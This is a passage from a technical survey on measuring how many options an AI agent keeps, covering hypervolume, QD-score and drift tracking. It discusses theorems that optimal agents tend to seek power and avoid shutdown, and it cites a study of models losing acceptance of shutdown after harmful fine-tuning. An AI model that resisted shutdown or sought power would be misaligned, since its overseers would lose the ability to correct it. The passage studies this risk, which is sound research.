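| Expected best, uniform rewards | 0.167 | 0.009 |
| Expected best, 1% chance of being useful | 0.0099 | 0.0091 |

If rewards are independent and all follow the same distribution, the expected best reward never falls as options are added. With uniform rewards, it ranks these sets in the same order as a count of their options does, and only the gaps between them differ. The two rankings can differ only if the reward distribution is not symmetric across options.

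One way to handle near-duplicate options is to give similar options similar rewards. For the traveller with a train, a red car and a blue car, the expected best reward is 0.75 if all three rewards are independent. If the two cars always have the same reward, it is 0.667, the same as for the train and one car. The second car then adds nothing, and the evaluator doesn't need a separate rule to discount it.

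### Comparing two states by their visit distributions

Turner and colleagues also look for comparisons that don't depend on one choice of reward distribution. They start with a policy's visit distribution:

f = e(s₀) + γ e(s₁) + γ² e(s₂) + …

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the policy visits, and e(s) is a list with a 1 for state s and a 0 for every other state. If moves are uncertain, each term is an average over the possible states. The policy's value is the sum of each state's entry in f times that state's reward. F(s), the set of visit distributions available from state s, therefore determines how much reward the agent can get from s under any reward function.

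In the main example, an agent can enter a left room, a right room or a permanent shutdown state. Each room has a lower and an upper state. From the lower state in either room, the agent can stay or move up. After moving up, it must come straight back down in the left room, but in the right room it can also stay up. So from the lower state, the left room offers two visit distributions (staying down and alternating), while the right room offers these two and a third (moving up and staying there).

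If we swap the labels of the two lower states, and those of the two upper states, both of the left room's distributions appear in the right room's set, so that set contains a copy of the left room's set. The definition allows only relabellings that swap pairs of states and leave the rest alone. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, POWER is 0.50 in the shutdown state, 0.58 in the lower left state and 0.67 in the lower right state.

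Turner and colleagues prove that if F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions of bounded rewards, at every discount factor. The copy can leave out visit distributions that are never the single best choice under any reward function, such as the one produced by alternating between two states when the agent could stay in whichever is better.

In this theorem, "most" refers to all the versions of a reward distribution that can be made by reassigning its rewards among the states. For any reward distribution, at least as many versions give s strictly more POWER than s′ as give s′ strictly more than s. The proof pairs each version that favours s′ with a different version that favours s, obtained by swapping the labels.

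Suppose a world has only three states: a shutdown state and two states in a room, where the agent can stay in either or move between them. The reward function gives 1 to one state and 0 to the other two, so there are three versions of it. In the version that rewards shutdown, an agent that is already shut down has a POWER of 1 and an agent in the room has 0. In the other two versions, the scores are reversed. An agent in the room therefore has the higher POWER in two of the three versions, even though the original reward function may be the one that favours shutdown.

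When the rewards for all states are independent and follow the same distribution, reassigning them among the states leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The theorem then guarantees that s has at least as much POWER as s′ for that distribution, not just for most versions of it. For other distributions, the theorem compares only two states at a time. The right room may have more POWER than the left in most versions, and the left room may have more than shutdown in most versions, but these needn't be the same versions. The theorem therefore does not show that most versions rank all three in that order.

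A state with more POWER also isn't necessarily the better destination for most goals. In another example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Yet with independent uniform rewards, the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. Going to the state with more POWER is a detour unless the agent's goal is the one outcome that only that state offers.

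### Choosing which goals to include

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to the distribution of rewards. If the only possible goal is to be in the shutdown state, that state has the highest POWER. Independent uniform rewards avoid this extreme but are still a strong assumption. They make a pit as likely as any other cell to be the best place on the grid, so when γ is close to 1, adding a pit that the agent can choose to enter raises the agent's POWER slightly.

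*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) uses a similar problem to criticise the theorem. Suppose a designer replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does harmless things, such as counting sheep, and which it can move around freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of what either room offers, and most reward functions favour entering it. Accepting this result would mean that designers could make agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland. A defender of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much the same, but then the number of states would no longer support the original conclusion about shutdown either.

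The second reply works for POWER as a measure if the evaluator builds the similarity between states into the rewards. With independent uniform rewards, a Dreamland of 100 states in which the agent can also stay put has a POWER of 0.99. If all 100 states always share one uniform reward, its POWER is 0.5, the same as for shutdown. But the reply doesn't work for the theorem's notion of "most", because reassigning rewards among states also produces reward assignments in which two nearly identical ways of counting sheep have very different rewards. An evaluator who knows which states are similar should calculate POWER with a suitable distribution instead of relying on the theorem.

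Choosing a suitable distribution requires evidence about future goals. If an agent serves people, their choices can provide some, but this evidence is hard to interpret because Kreps's formula uses only the product of a taste's probability and the values it assigns. A likely but minor need can therefore have the same effect as an unlikely but important one. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini extended Kreps's model to a richer collection of choices and obtained uniqueness results that his version could not provide. *Preference for flexibility and random choice* (2013) shows that an observer who sees both which sets people choose and what they later pick from them can identify the probabilities as well, if those people correctly anticipate their future choices. The paper also covers people who completely overlook some of their future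 tastes. A distribution based only on what users expect to need would omit the goals they overlook.

For a working agent, a log of past tasks is a more practical starting point, though it will contain few emergencies. An evaluator could report POWER once with the logged frequencies and once with extra weight on rare but important tasks. If losing an option matters in only one of the two results, readers can see which weighting is responsible.

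### From optimal policies to trained agents

Turner and colleagues also conclude that, under certain conditions on the environment, actions that keep more options open are both higher in POWER and optimal for most reward functions, in the same sense of "most". Policies that maximise average reward therefore tend to avoid shutdown when it is a state with no exit.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that an agent pursues its own goals, not reassigned versions of them. Many other value functions favour crime, but that does not make a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her likely to become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible acts increases the number of value functions that favour crime, but hardly increases the chance that the person has one. Similarly, an agent trained to accept shutdown may be very unlikely to end up with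 the reassigned rewards that would make it resist.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that some reassignments may be more likely than others and that designers try to specify good reward functions, though this may be hard. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the results beyond optimal policies to "retargetable" decision procedures, which would pursue different outcomes if someone changed their parameters. Turner argues that useful training processes are often retargetable, and proves that the proportion of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking rises with the amount of power at stake.

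This answers the complaint that trained agents are rarely optimal. It does not show how likely training is to produce any particular setting, because even a large proportion of the possible settings could have a small probability of arising. The objection therefore seems right about predictions of behaviour. It matters much less for POWER as a measure of options, since an evaluator can ask how well an agent could serve other goals without claiming that it has them. Whether advanced AI systems would seek power over people also depends on what goals they would have and how far they would go to achieve them.

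POWER assumes the agent always finds the best policy, which is a more serious problem for measurement. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would pick the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say an ordinary buyer has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the policy the agent would actually use.

In their example, an agent can go left, where half of its actions lead to one end state and half to another. It can also go right, where there are three end states, but two of them each require one particular action from an extremely large set. With independent uniform rewards, the left state has a POWER of 0.667 and the right state has 0.75. An agent that hasn't found the two rare actions can reach only one of the three end states on the right, so for that agent the right state's POWER drops to 0.5, while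 the left state's stays at 0.667.

An evaluator can estimate the second version by sampling goals, starting the agent from the same state each time, telling it which goal to pursue, and averaging the rewards it obtains after the starting state. Unlike a log of ordinary behaviour, this test gives the agent a reason to use options that its usual task doesn't require. But a low score may also mean the agent misunderstood the goals, so the evaluator should first check that it can pursue each goal in a setting where that goal is easy to reach.

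## How the reference point and the environment's design change the result

POWER depends on which goals an evaluator includes, and the other measures depend on choices that are easier to overlook. Some are settings of the measure itself, such as the reference point of a hypervolume. Others belong to the environment, such as the length of an episode or the list of tools an agent receives. If one of these settings changes between two measurements, the result can fall sharply even though the agent hasn't changed. (Comparing an agent's options with those it would have had if it had done nothing involves choosing a baseline, which a later section covers.)

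### How a reference point can reverse a ranking

Suppose an evaluator scores the policies of two delivery robots on delay and energy use, where lower is better. Robot A has two policies, which score (0, 5) and (5, 0). Robot B has four, which score (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). No policy dominates any other. To compare the robots by hypervolume, the evaluator chooses a reference point (r, r). For each robot, the evaluator then measures the area of the scores that are better than this point and that at least one of the robot's policies matches or beats.

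The whole square from (0, 0) to (r, r) has an area of r². A's policies cover all of it except a five-by-five square in the corner. B has no policy that scores below 1 on either objective, so it leaves a strip uncovered along each axis, as well as a few squares near the corner. If r is at least 5, the areas are

A: r² − 25

B: r² − 2r − 5

| Reference point | A's hypervolume | B's hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
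| (6, 6) | 11 | 19 |
| (8, 8) | 39 | 43 |
| (10, 10) | 75 | 75 |
| (12, 12) | 119 | 115 |
| (20, 20) | 375 | 355 |

B leads when r is below 10, and A leads above that. Moving the reference point outwards by one unit always adds two more units of area to A than to B, because A's policies reach the axes. Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2020), in *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, describe the general pattern that a distant reference point favours extreme solutions, while a near one gives more weight to less extreme ones.

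A small change in the reference point can reverse which of two sets scores higher. Li and Yao (2017), in *Dominance Move*, give an example in which one set scores 44 and the other 40 with the reference point at (11, 9), but the first scores 48 and the second 49 with the point at (10, 11).

The same effect can produce a false decline. If the evaluator moves the reference point from (8, 8) to (6, 6), B's hypervolume falls from 43 to 19, even though the robot has the same four policies with the same scores. Someone who saw only the two hypervolumes might conclude that the robot had lost more than half its options.

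The reference point also determines which real losses show up in the hypervolume. With a reference point (r, r), where r is at least 4, B's hypervolume falls by 1 if it loses the middle policy (2, 3) and by r − 4 if it loses the end policy (1, 4). At (20, 20), losing the end policy therefore lowers the hypervolume 16 times as much as losing the middle one, which lowers it by only 0.3%. At (4, 4), losing the end policy has no effect. At (5, 5), losing any one of the four policies lowers the hypervolume by 1. This suits an evaluator who wants to notice the loss of any of them, but A's hypervolume is zero at that reference point.

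### Advice on choosing the point

Li, Chen and Yao (2020), in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*, give guidance on choosing and using measures such as hypervolume in software engineering. They begin by noting that it is still unclear how to set parameters such as the reference point, particularly when the user has preferences among the objectives.

The usual advice is to start from the nadir point, which combines the worst score on each objective among the policies on the Pareto front. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (Tang, Liang and Li, 2026) describes the common practice of setting the reference point slightly beyond the nadir point, for example at 1.1 times its value. If the true front is unknown, researchers pool the results of all the methods they are comparing and use the best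 of those. For the two robots, the pooled nadir point is (5, 5), which puts the reference point at (5.5, 5.5). B then leads by 14.25 to 5.25.

This advice fails when some methods are much worse than others. The weak methods' solutions lie beyond the reference point and add nothing to their scores, so only the best method might score above zero. Tang and colleagues had this problem on large tasks. Once an agent scores zero, the measure also can't detect any further loss.

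Their remedy is to generate random solutions, keep those that no other random solution dominates, and base the reference point on them. When lower scores are better, the point for objective i is

rᵢ = maxᵢ + (maxᵢ − minᵢ)/10

where maxᵢ and minᵢ are the highest and lowest scores on that objective among the solutions kept. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization*, use the same rule. In their route-planning test with 500 cities, one method did worse than random sampling, with a hypervolume of 2,490 compared with 3,970, but still scored above zero. The best method scored about 45,000.

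A reference point based on random solutions may be far from the best ones, which gives extreme solutions more weight. In a knapsack-packing test, Ren and colleagues' method had a hypervolume of 91.8 million, against 90.7 million for the best rival. They note that their method found more varied solutions, while rivals of this type came slightly closer to the best possible scores. A nearer reference point might have narrowed or reversed this small lead. Random sampling also gives a slightly different point each time, so researchers who use the rule should publish the point's coordinates as well as the formula.

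Daulton and colleagues considered resetting the reference point in every round of a search to lie just beyond the current nadir. On problems with unbroken fronts, the results were similar on average to those with a fixed point but more variable, and they warn that resetting could miss parts of a front with gaps. A more serious fault for measuring change is that a moving point can hide improvement. Applying the formula above to B's own policies gives a point of (4.3, 4.3) and a hypervolume of 4.89. If all four policies then improve by one unit on both objectives, the point moves with them and the hypervolume stays at 4.89. If the point were fixed at (4.3, 4.3), the hypervolume would rise to 12.49.

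The reference point matters even more when there are many objectives. Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to control traffic lights at a junction with 16 inbound lanes. Each lane had its own objective, a negative score that worsened as cars waited longer. With a reference point of −10,000 for every lane, their method's hypervolume was 38 times that of the algorithm it builds on. If each hypervolume came from a single policy with the same score in every lane, those scores would be about −1,060 for their method and −2,880 for the original algorithm. With a reference point of −20,000, the ratio between the same two policies' hypervolumes would be only 5.

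A reference point can also express a requirement. In a second task, landing a spacecraft, one of the five objectives was positive for a successful landing and negative for a crash. Park and Sung set the reference point for that objective at zero, so a policy that usually crashed added nothing to the hypervolume, however little fuel it used. One of the methods they tested had a hypervolume of zero. This seems better than treating a safe landing as one objective among equals. Li and colleagues criticise studies that treat validity in a similar way when configuring software products, where a cheap product with many features is useless if it is invalid. Park and Sung state the reference point beside each result and also report hypervolumes for other points, so readers can check whether the ranking of methods depends on the choice of point.

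Evaluators can avoid reference points by comparing two sets directly. Li and Yao propose a measure called dominance move, which is the smallest total distance that one set's solutions must move so that every solution in the other set is matched or beaten on all objectives. A's policies would have to move 4 units to match or beat B's, while B's would have to move only 2 for the reverse, so B is better by this measure. If B loses either (1, 4) or (2, 3), its remaining policies must move 1 unit to make up for the loss, so both losses get the same score.

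However, Li and Yao provide an exact method of calculation only for two objectives. The measure also adds distances on different objectives, so recording delay in seconds instead of minutes could change which robot ranks higher. With hypervolume, a change of units multiplies every result by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

### The range behind a QD-score

Because raw quality can be negative, researchers often rescale it before calculating a QD-score. Flageat, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning*, define the score as

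QD-score = Σ (fᵢ − f_min)/(f_max − f_min)

where fᵢ is the quality of the solution in cell i. Their main definition takes the lowest and highest quality from the solutions being scored, while a proof in their appendix uses a fixed interval that includes the scores from every method. The difference matters, as an archive with three filled cells shows.

| Qualities in the archive | QD-score using the archive's own range | QD-score using a fixed range of −100 to 200 |
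|---|---|---|
| 20, 60, 100 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 20, 60, 180 (the best solution improves) | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| −60, 20, 60, 100 (a poor solution fills a new cell) | 2.25 | 1.73 |

The archive's own range causes two problems that the fixed range avoids. Improving the best solution lowers the score, because the other solutions look worse by comparison, and adding a very poor solution raises it by half, because the others look better.

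The score still depends on which fixed range is chosen. If the bottom of the range were −10,000, the original archive would score 2.96, almost its number of filled cells. A very low floor therefore makes the QD-score close to a count of filled cells. Flageat and colleagues recommend also plotting the number of cells whose quality reaches each threshold. The area under this curve is proportional to the QD-score, but the curve also shows whether a fall in the score came from lost cells or from lower quality.

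### Horizon and state description

On the five-by-five grid, the number of cells an agent can reach depends on how many steps the evaluator allows.

| Steps | From the centre | From a corner | From the centre, with an obstacle to the west |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 13 | 6 | 11 |
| 4 | 25 | 15 | 24 |
| 8 | 25 | 25 | 24 |

Moving to the corner removes more than half the agent's options over a two-step horizon, but none over an eight-step horizon. The obstacle puts two cells out of reach within two steps, its own and the one behind it. Within four steps the agent can walk around the obstacle, so it loses only the obstacle's own cell.

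An evaluator should choose the horizon according to how much time the agent will have. The two-step count is the relevant one if a robot must leave a room within two steps of an alarm, but the eight-step count is more useful if it has all day. The time covered by a fixed number of steps can also change without anyone noticing. If engineers double the number of control steps per second, 100 steps cover half as much time as before, so a healthy robot's measured reachable area would shrink.

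The result depends just as much on what the state description includes. Suppose the grid contains a lamp, and a sixth action switches it on or off from anywhere. If the state includes the lamp, the agent at the centre has 18 two-step outcomes instead of 13: 13 cells with the lamp as it was, and 5 cells with the lamp switched. Over eight steps, it has 50 outcomes instead of 25. When the bulb fails, the two-step count drops from 18 to 13, although the agent can still reach every cell it could before.

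Counting outcomes doesn't show whether a lamp in the room is important or irrelevant, so Ji and colleagues restricted SEE to chosen variables, such as the position of a ball. For a language-model agent, the evaluator must decide whether the state includes the transcript of everything the agent has done. If it does, different sequences of actions always lead to different states, and the number of outcomes grows with every step even if the agent changes nothing outside its transcript.

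### Cell size and archive bounds

Flageat and colleagues use archives of different sizes for the same simulated four-legged ant. When the task is to run forwards, the behaviour descriptor is the share of time each foot spends on the ground, divided into five intervals per foot, which gives 625 cells. When the task is to reach every part of a floor, the descriptor is the ant's final position, and the archive has 10,000 cells. They report coverage as the number of filled cells, but 600 filled cells would be 96% of the first archive and 6% of the second.

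Smaller cells separate behaviours that larger ones would merge, but they can also hide a loss. For example, if a feature that runs from 0 to 1 is divided into ten cells, 100 policies spaced evenly along it fill all ten. If training then squeezes the policies into the lower half of the range, they fill only five. With 1,000 cells, the policies fill 100 cells both before and after training, because each still has a cell to itself. To detect this kind of narrowing, an evaluator needs cells large enough for several policies to share.

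The outer bounds also affect measured coverage. In *The Quality-Diversity Transformer*, Macé, Boige and colleagues (2023) measured the final position of a similar ant and limited each axis to the range from −15 to 15, because the methods they were testing tended to stay within it. That range is sensible for comparing those methods, but with bounds of −30 to 30 and cells of the same size, an ant that covered the whole original area would have a coverage of 25% instead of 100%. If a later ant learned to walk 20 units along one axis and then lost the ability, an archive that ends at 15 would record neither the gain nor the loss. The right bounds also depend on the horizon, since an ant can walk further in a longer episode than in the 250 steps used here.

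### Noise and behaviours that don't repeat

MAP-Elites normally runs each new policy only once, so in a noisy environment it can count one unreliable policy as many different ones. Suppose a policy is equally likely to end up in any of 100 cells. If a researcher runs 100 copies of it once each and stores them, the copies will fill about 63 different cells on average. If the researcher then removes the noise, all the copies will end up in the same cell and the count will fall to 1, even though the agent's behaviour has become more reliable.

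To find out how common such errors are, Flageat and colleagues ran every stored policy 50 more times, averaged its quality and descriptor over these runs, and placed the policies in a new archive. On the task of reaching every part of the floor, two versions of MAP-Elites lost up to 80% of both their coverage and their QD-score. Random search found fewer solutions, but they held up better when re-evaluated. The researchers explain that MAP-Elites tends to keep "lucky" policies, which did better in their one run than they do on average, while random search has no mechanism for favouring them.

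Macé and colleagues found the same problem even though the physics and the policies in their tests were deterministic. Only the ant's starting state was random, and even slight changes to it could make the same policy take the ant to very different places. They propose a measure called spread, the average distance between the descriptors of every pair of runs. Their version of MAP-Elites takes spread into account before it stores a policy, and they report that it produces much more consistent behaviour.

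Measuring spread can also reveal when an average is misleading. If a policy takes a robot 10 metres to the left half the time and 10 metres to the right otherwise, its average final position is the starting point. An archive based on averages would place the policy there, although the robot never stops there. Macé and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier method that summarises several runs by their median. In this example, the spread of about 10 metres would show an evaluator that the average is unreliable.

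An evaluator who wants to count executable options should set a target for each cell, such as stopping within half a metre of its centre, and count only the policies that meet it in most new runs. The number of runs must stay the same across measurements. If one hit is enough for a policy to count, extra runs give it more chances and the count will rise.

### Lists of actions and tools

A language-model agent usually acts through tools, such as a web search or a function that cancels an order, and developers give the model a written list describing them. The length of this list is easy to report but is a poor measure of the agent's options. For example, the simulated cyber attacker described earlier can use only some of its 1,034 listed actions at any moment.

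Suppose a company expands its office assistant's list from 10 tools to 40. Of the 30 new tools, 20 duplicate old ones under different names and 6 need permissions the assistant lacks. The other 4 add new options, so the assistant has 14 available options. If it also starts to confuse tools with similar descriptions, it may reliably carry out only 9 of the 14. The list has quadrupled, but the number of executable options has fallen from 10 to 9.

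The control an agent loses through such confusion can be measured in bits. If 40 tools all have different effects and the agent always picks the right one, it has log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits, of control over what happens. If the tools come in groups of four and the agent always finds the right group but picks at random within it, it has 3.32 bits, the same as if it had ten tools and never confused them.

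A shorter list of tools can give an agent more options than a longer one. If a developer replaces ten file-handling tools with a single command line, the agent may be able to do almost anything the computer allows. Evaluators should therefore count the outcomes that tools make possible rather than the tools themselves.

Error messages also affect the result, as with the invalid tool calls in Song and colleagues' τ-bench tests. Suppose an agent has five working tools and can make three kinds of invalid call, each with its own error message. With eight distinguishable responses, it has up to 3 bits of control. If a developer gives all invalid calls the same message, six responses remain and the maximum falls to 2.58 bits, even though the agent has lost nothing useful.

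An evaluator can test whether a longer tool list helps by giving the same model the same tasks with each list. Some tasks should need only the old tools, to show whether the new ones get in the way, and others should need the new tools. The evaluator should run each task several times and check the result in the environment rather than rely on the model's account of what it did.

### A record to publish with each result

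Readers can interpret a measure of options only if they know its settings. The five entries in the table cover most of the choices above, with examples for a walking robot and for a customer-service agent based on a language model.

| Entry | Walking robot, measured by QD-score | Customer-service agent, measured by a count |
|---|---|---|
| Option definition | A cell whose policy stops within half a metre of its centre in at least 9 of 10 fresh runs | A type of request that the agent completes in at least 9 of 10 attempts |
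| Behaviour descriptor | Final position in metres, from −15 to 15 on each axis, in 30 × 30 cells | Final contents of the order database, ignoring the wording of messages |
| Horizon | 250 steps, at 20 steps per second | 30 tool calls |
| Reference point | Fixed quality range of −100 to 200 | None needed |
| Environment version | Simulator release, floor layout and distribution of starting states | Tool descriptions, permissions, error messages and starting database |

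Evaluators should also publish the raw results wherever they can, such as each policy's score on every objective. Anyone can then recalculate hypervolume with a different reference point, or coverage with different cells, without running the agent again. A change of horizon or environment version is harder to correct for afterwards, so it is worth keeping a copy of the old agent to test under the new settings.

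## Tracking a measure over time

An evaluator who has recorded a measure's settings can repeat the measurement weekly, or on each saved version of a model in training, and watch for a drop. Readings vary a little even when the agent has not changed, so a drop is informative only if it is larger than chance would produce.

### Fixed probes and repeated runs

Every measurement should start from the same set of situations, called probes. For a robot these might be 50 starting positions, and for a customer-service agent 50 requests, with the order database restored before each one. Logs of everyday work are a poor substitute because the situations in them can change. If customers begin to send simpler requests, the logs will show a smaller range of behaviour even if the agent hasn't changed. The evaluator should also keep the probes out of the training data, or the measurements will end up showing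 how the agent behaves in situations it has trained on.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured each model version twice to find out how far readings move by chance. The study concerns traits such as self-interest and acceptance of shutdown, but the procedure also applies to variety. For each of these two traits, each measurement used 30 questions in six paraphrases each. Both measurements come from the same model, so the true difference between them is zero. Over 40 versions, the measured differences in self-interest averaged only 0.6 percentage points, but a typical difference was about 3 points in either direction.

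Kaplan calculates an interval for each comparison by redrawing the questions at random, with repeats allowed, 10,000 times and recalculating the result each time. Each question is drawn with all its paraphrases, because their answers tend to agree and treating them as independent evidence would make the interval too narrow. The smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, plus 0.84 for the 80%). If the difference between two weekly readings has a standard error of 0.1 bits, the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.28 bits but may well miss one of 0.1 bits. Halving the smallest detectable fall takes four times as many questions.

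Sampling settings also need to stay fixed, and measuring at only one setting may not be enough. Kaplan took a model that can reason before answering and trained it on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model gave the unselfish answer 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. An evaluator who switched reasoning off between two measurements would see a sudden large drop, and one who always left it on would see almost no change.

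Readings can also vary with the server. Those of Kaplan's unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers, and Kaplan ran that model in every session as a control. In a long series, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent's parameters) can serve as the control. If the old checkpoint's reading falls along with the current agent's, something in the measurement has probably changed.

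Repeated readings of one checkpoint don't show how much training runs differ. Someone who claims that a training method narrows agents, and not just that one agent has narrowed, needs several runs with different random seeds. They should treat each run as one data point, no matter how many probes the agent answered.

### Sample size and unseen behaviours

The number of distinct behaviours in a log depends on how many runs the log contains. An agent with k equally likely behaviours shows, on average,

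k · [1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ]

of them in n runs. With ten behaviours, that is 6.5 in 10 runs and 9.6 in 30. If an engineer saves storage by logging 10 runs a week instead of 30, the count falls by about a third while the agent stays the same. Entropy calculated directly from the observed shares has the same bias. With 30 runs from ten equally likely behaviours, it comes out about 0.2 bits too low.

Ecologists face this problem when they compare the species in a large catch with those in a small one. Their usual remedy is rarefaction, which works out how many kinds the larger sample would have contained if it had been as small as the other. If kind i appears nᵢ times in a sample of N, a random subsample of m contains on average

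Σ [1 − C(N − nᵢ, m) / C(N, m)]

kinds, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that the subsample misses kind i altogether.

Suppose an agent's 30 runs in March show seven behaviours, which appear 12, 8, 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times, and its 10 runs in April show four. For m = 10, the rarefaction formula gives an expected 4.4 behaviours for March, so seeing four in April is no sign of a loss. Rarefaction assumes that the runs are independent and that the smaller log is a fair sample. It can't correct for a logging system that keeps only the longest runs, for example.

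Rarefaction throws information away, since it never asks what the larger sample missed. Anne Chao's estimator of 1984, now known as Chao1, uses the rare kinds for this. If S kinds appear in n runs, f₁ of them once and f₂ of them twice, the estimated total is

S + (n − 1)/n · f₁² / (2f₂)

When some kinds appear only once, others have probably been missed. In 10 runs from ten equally likely behaviours, the average values are S = 6.51, f₁ = 3.87 and f₂ = 1.94, and the formula gives 10.0. When the probabilities are unequal, the estimate tends to be too low. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the method to music, stresses that it gives the minimum number of unseen kinds to expect, so the share already seen is at most what the estimate implies. The related Good–Turing formula estimates the probability that the next run will show something new. *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the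 Pitman–Yor Process* (2026) gives this estimate as f₁/n, which is 10% for the March log.

Chao1 is less suitable for tracking because it depends heavily on a few rare events. Its estimate of the March total is 11.4, but it would have been 8.0 if one of the 12 runs of the most common behaviour had instead repeated one of the three rare ones. Sorting errors also distort the estimate, because a classifier that mistakes an odd version of a familiar behaviour for a new one increases f₁. A rarefied count gives a steadier series, and Chao1 is more useful as a warning that the sample was too small.

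Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, apply unseen-species methods to language models. They use a smoothed estimator of a kind that, in *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015), beat several that ecologists use on real data such as word counts and skin bacteria. It predicts how many new kinds would appear in t times as many further queries:

Σ hₛfₛ, with hₛ = −(−t)ˢ · P(at least s heads in k tosses)

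The sum runs from s = 1 to k, fₛ is the number of kinds that appear s times, and each toss lands heads with probability 1/(t + 1).

In one test, researchers asked nine models 1,000 times each to invent a dream job, and merged answers with similar meanings. A small Llama model produced 770 distinct jobs, with an estimated total of 3,386. DeepSeek-V3 produced 7, with an estimated total of 10.

These job totals call for some caution because they extrapolate to 100 times the sample. The researchers checked the method on theorem names by hiding part of the answers and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but they extrapolated to at most three times the sample. At 100 times, the smoothing limits how large the estimate can be. With k at 10, the highest value the researchers considered for theorems, a model that never repeated a job in 1,000 answers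 would get an estimate of about 10,500, however many jobs it could invent. For seven of the nine models, the jobs seen were 21% to 24% of the estimated total, so the estimate ranked those models almost exactly as the plain count of jobs seen did.

The estimate also applies to only one prompt and one way of sampling. Li and colleagues found that the observed and estimated totals for theorems were both higher with clearer instructions, a higher temperature (a setting that makes unlikely words more common) and no cut-off for improbable words. Lowering the temperature between measurements could therefore cause a false fall in the estimate, which correcting for sample size would not remove.

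### Estimators that change between readings

Several of the measures described earlier rely on a trained network, and retraining the network changes the scale. AURORA, a quality-diversity method for robots, learns its behaviour descriptor by compressing the robot's sensor records with an encoder, which it retrains as new policies arrive. Suppose ten policies are spaced 1.2 units apart along a line, and a policy counts as distinct only if it is at least 1 unit from those already counted. All ten count, but if a retrained encoder halves every distance, only five do. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues point out that nobody knows the bounds of a learned descriptor space in advance, so a fixed grid would not solve the problem.

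*Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories* (2022) describes how AURORA recomputes the descriptors of all stored policies after each retraining. An evaluator can likewise keep old checkpoints and measure them again with each retrained estimator. If the old estimator gave 3.0 bits for a checkpoint and the new one gives 2.6, later readings are comparable with the 2.6. Measuring the whole history again is safer than shifting every old reading by 0.4, because retraining may stretch one part of the scale more than another.

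The number of policies stored by one variant of AURORA would not be useful for tracking. This variant, described in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021), adjusts the minimum distance until the archive's size approaches a chosen target, so the number of stored policies depends mainly on that target. If the robot's behaviour narrowed, the minimum distance would shrink and the count could stay the same.

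Freezing the estimator keeps the scale constant, but a frozen classifier may not recognise behaviours that the agent learns later, so it helps to run a retrained version alongside it. If the frozen version's readings fall and the retrained version's don't, the agent may have replaced old behaviours with new ones.

Contrastive estimators, which pick the true item out of a set of decoys, also have a ceiling. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the standard estimate cannot exceed log K, where K is the number of items compared, including the true one. The ceiling is 6 bits with 64 items and 3 bits with 8. If an agent's true mutual information is 7 bits, an 8-item estimate will be near 3, and it may stay there even if the true value falls to 4. An engineer who cuts the comparison set from 64 items to 8 to save memory can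 also halve the estimate when the agent hasn't changed.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves a more general limit. No method can guarantee with high confidence, for every possible distribution, a lower bound above about 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples. For 1,000 samples, the limit is about 19 nats, or 27 bits. The agents in the empowerment experiments above achieved far less than that, so the main concern is the limit set by the number of decoys. If a series stays flat close to log K, that is a reason to add decoys and measure the stored checkpoints again.

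### Detecting a fall

Once the scale is stable, the evaluator needs a rule for deciding when a run of low readings is more than bad luck. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up shortfalls. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) uses the version for rises to monitor systems of many agents. With the sign reversed to catch falls, it is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + target − slack − xₜ)

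where xₜ is the latest reading, S₀ is zero, and the alarm goes off when Sₜ reaches a threshold. Here is an invented series with a target of 3.0 bits, a slack of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.8.

| Reading (bits) | 2.9 minus the reading | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 (alarm) |

The sum never goes below zero. Otherwise, a year of good readings would build up a large negative total, and a real fall would have to cancel it before the alarm could go off. The slack makes the sum drift downwards while the agent is unchanged. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper on radio signals, explains that without this drift the sum can cross the threshold when nothing has changed. The paper sets the offset halfway between the values expected before and after the change. By that rule, a slack of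 0.1 suits a fall from 3.0 to 2.8.

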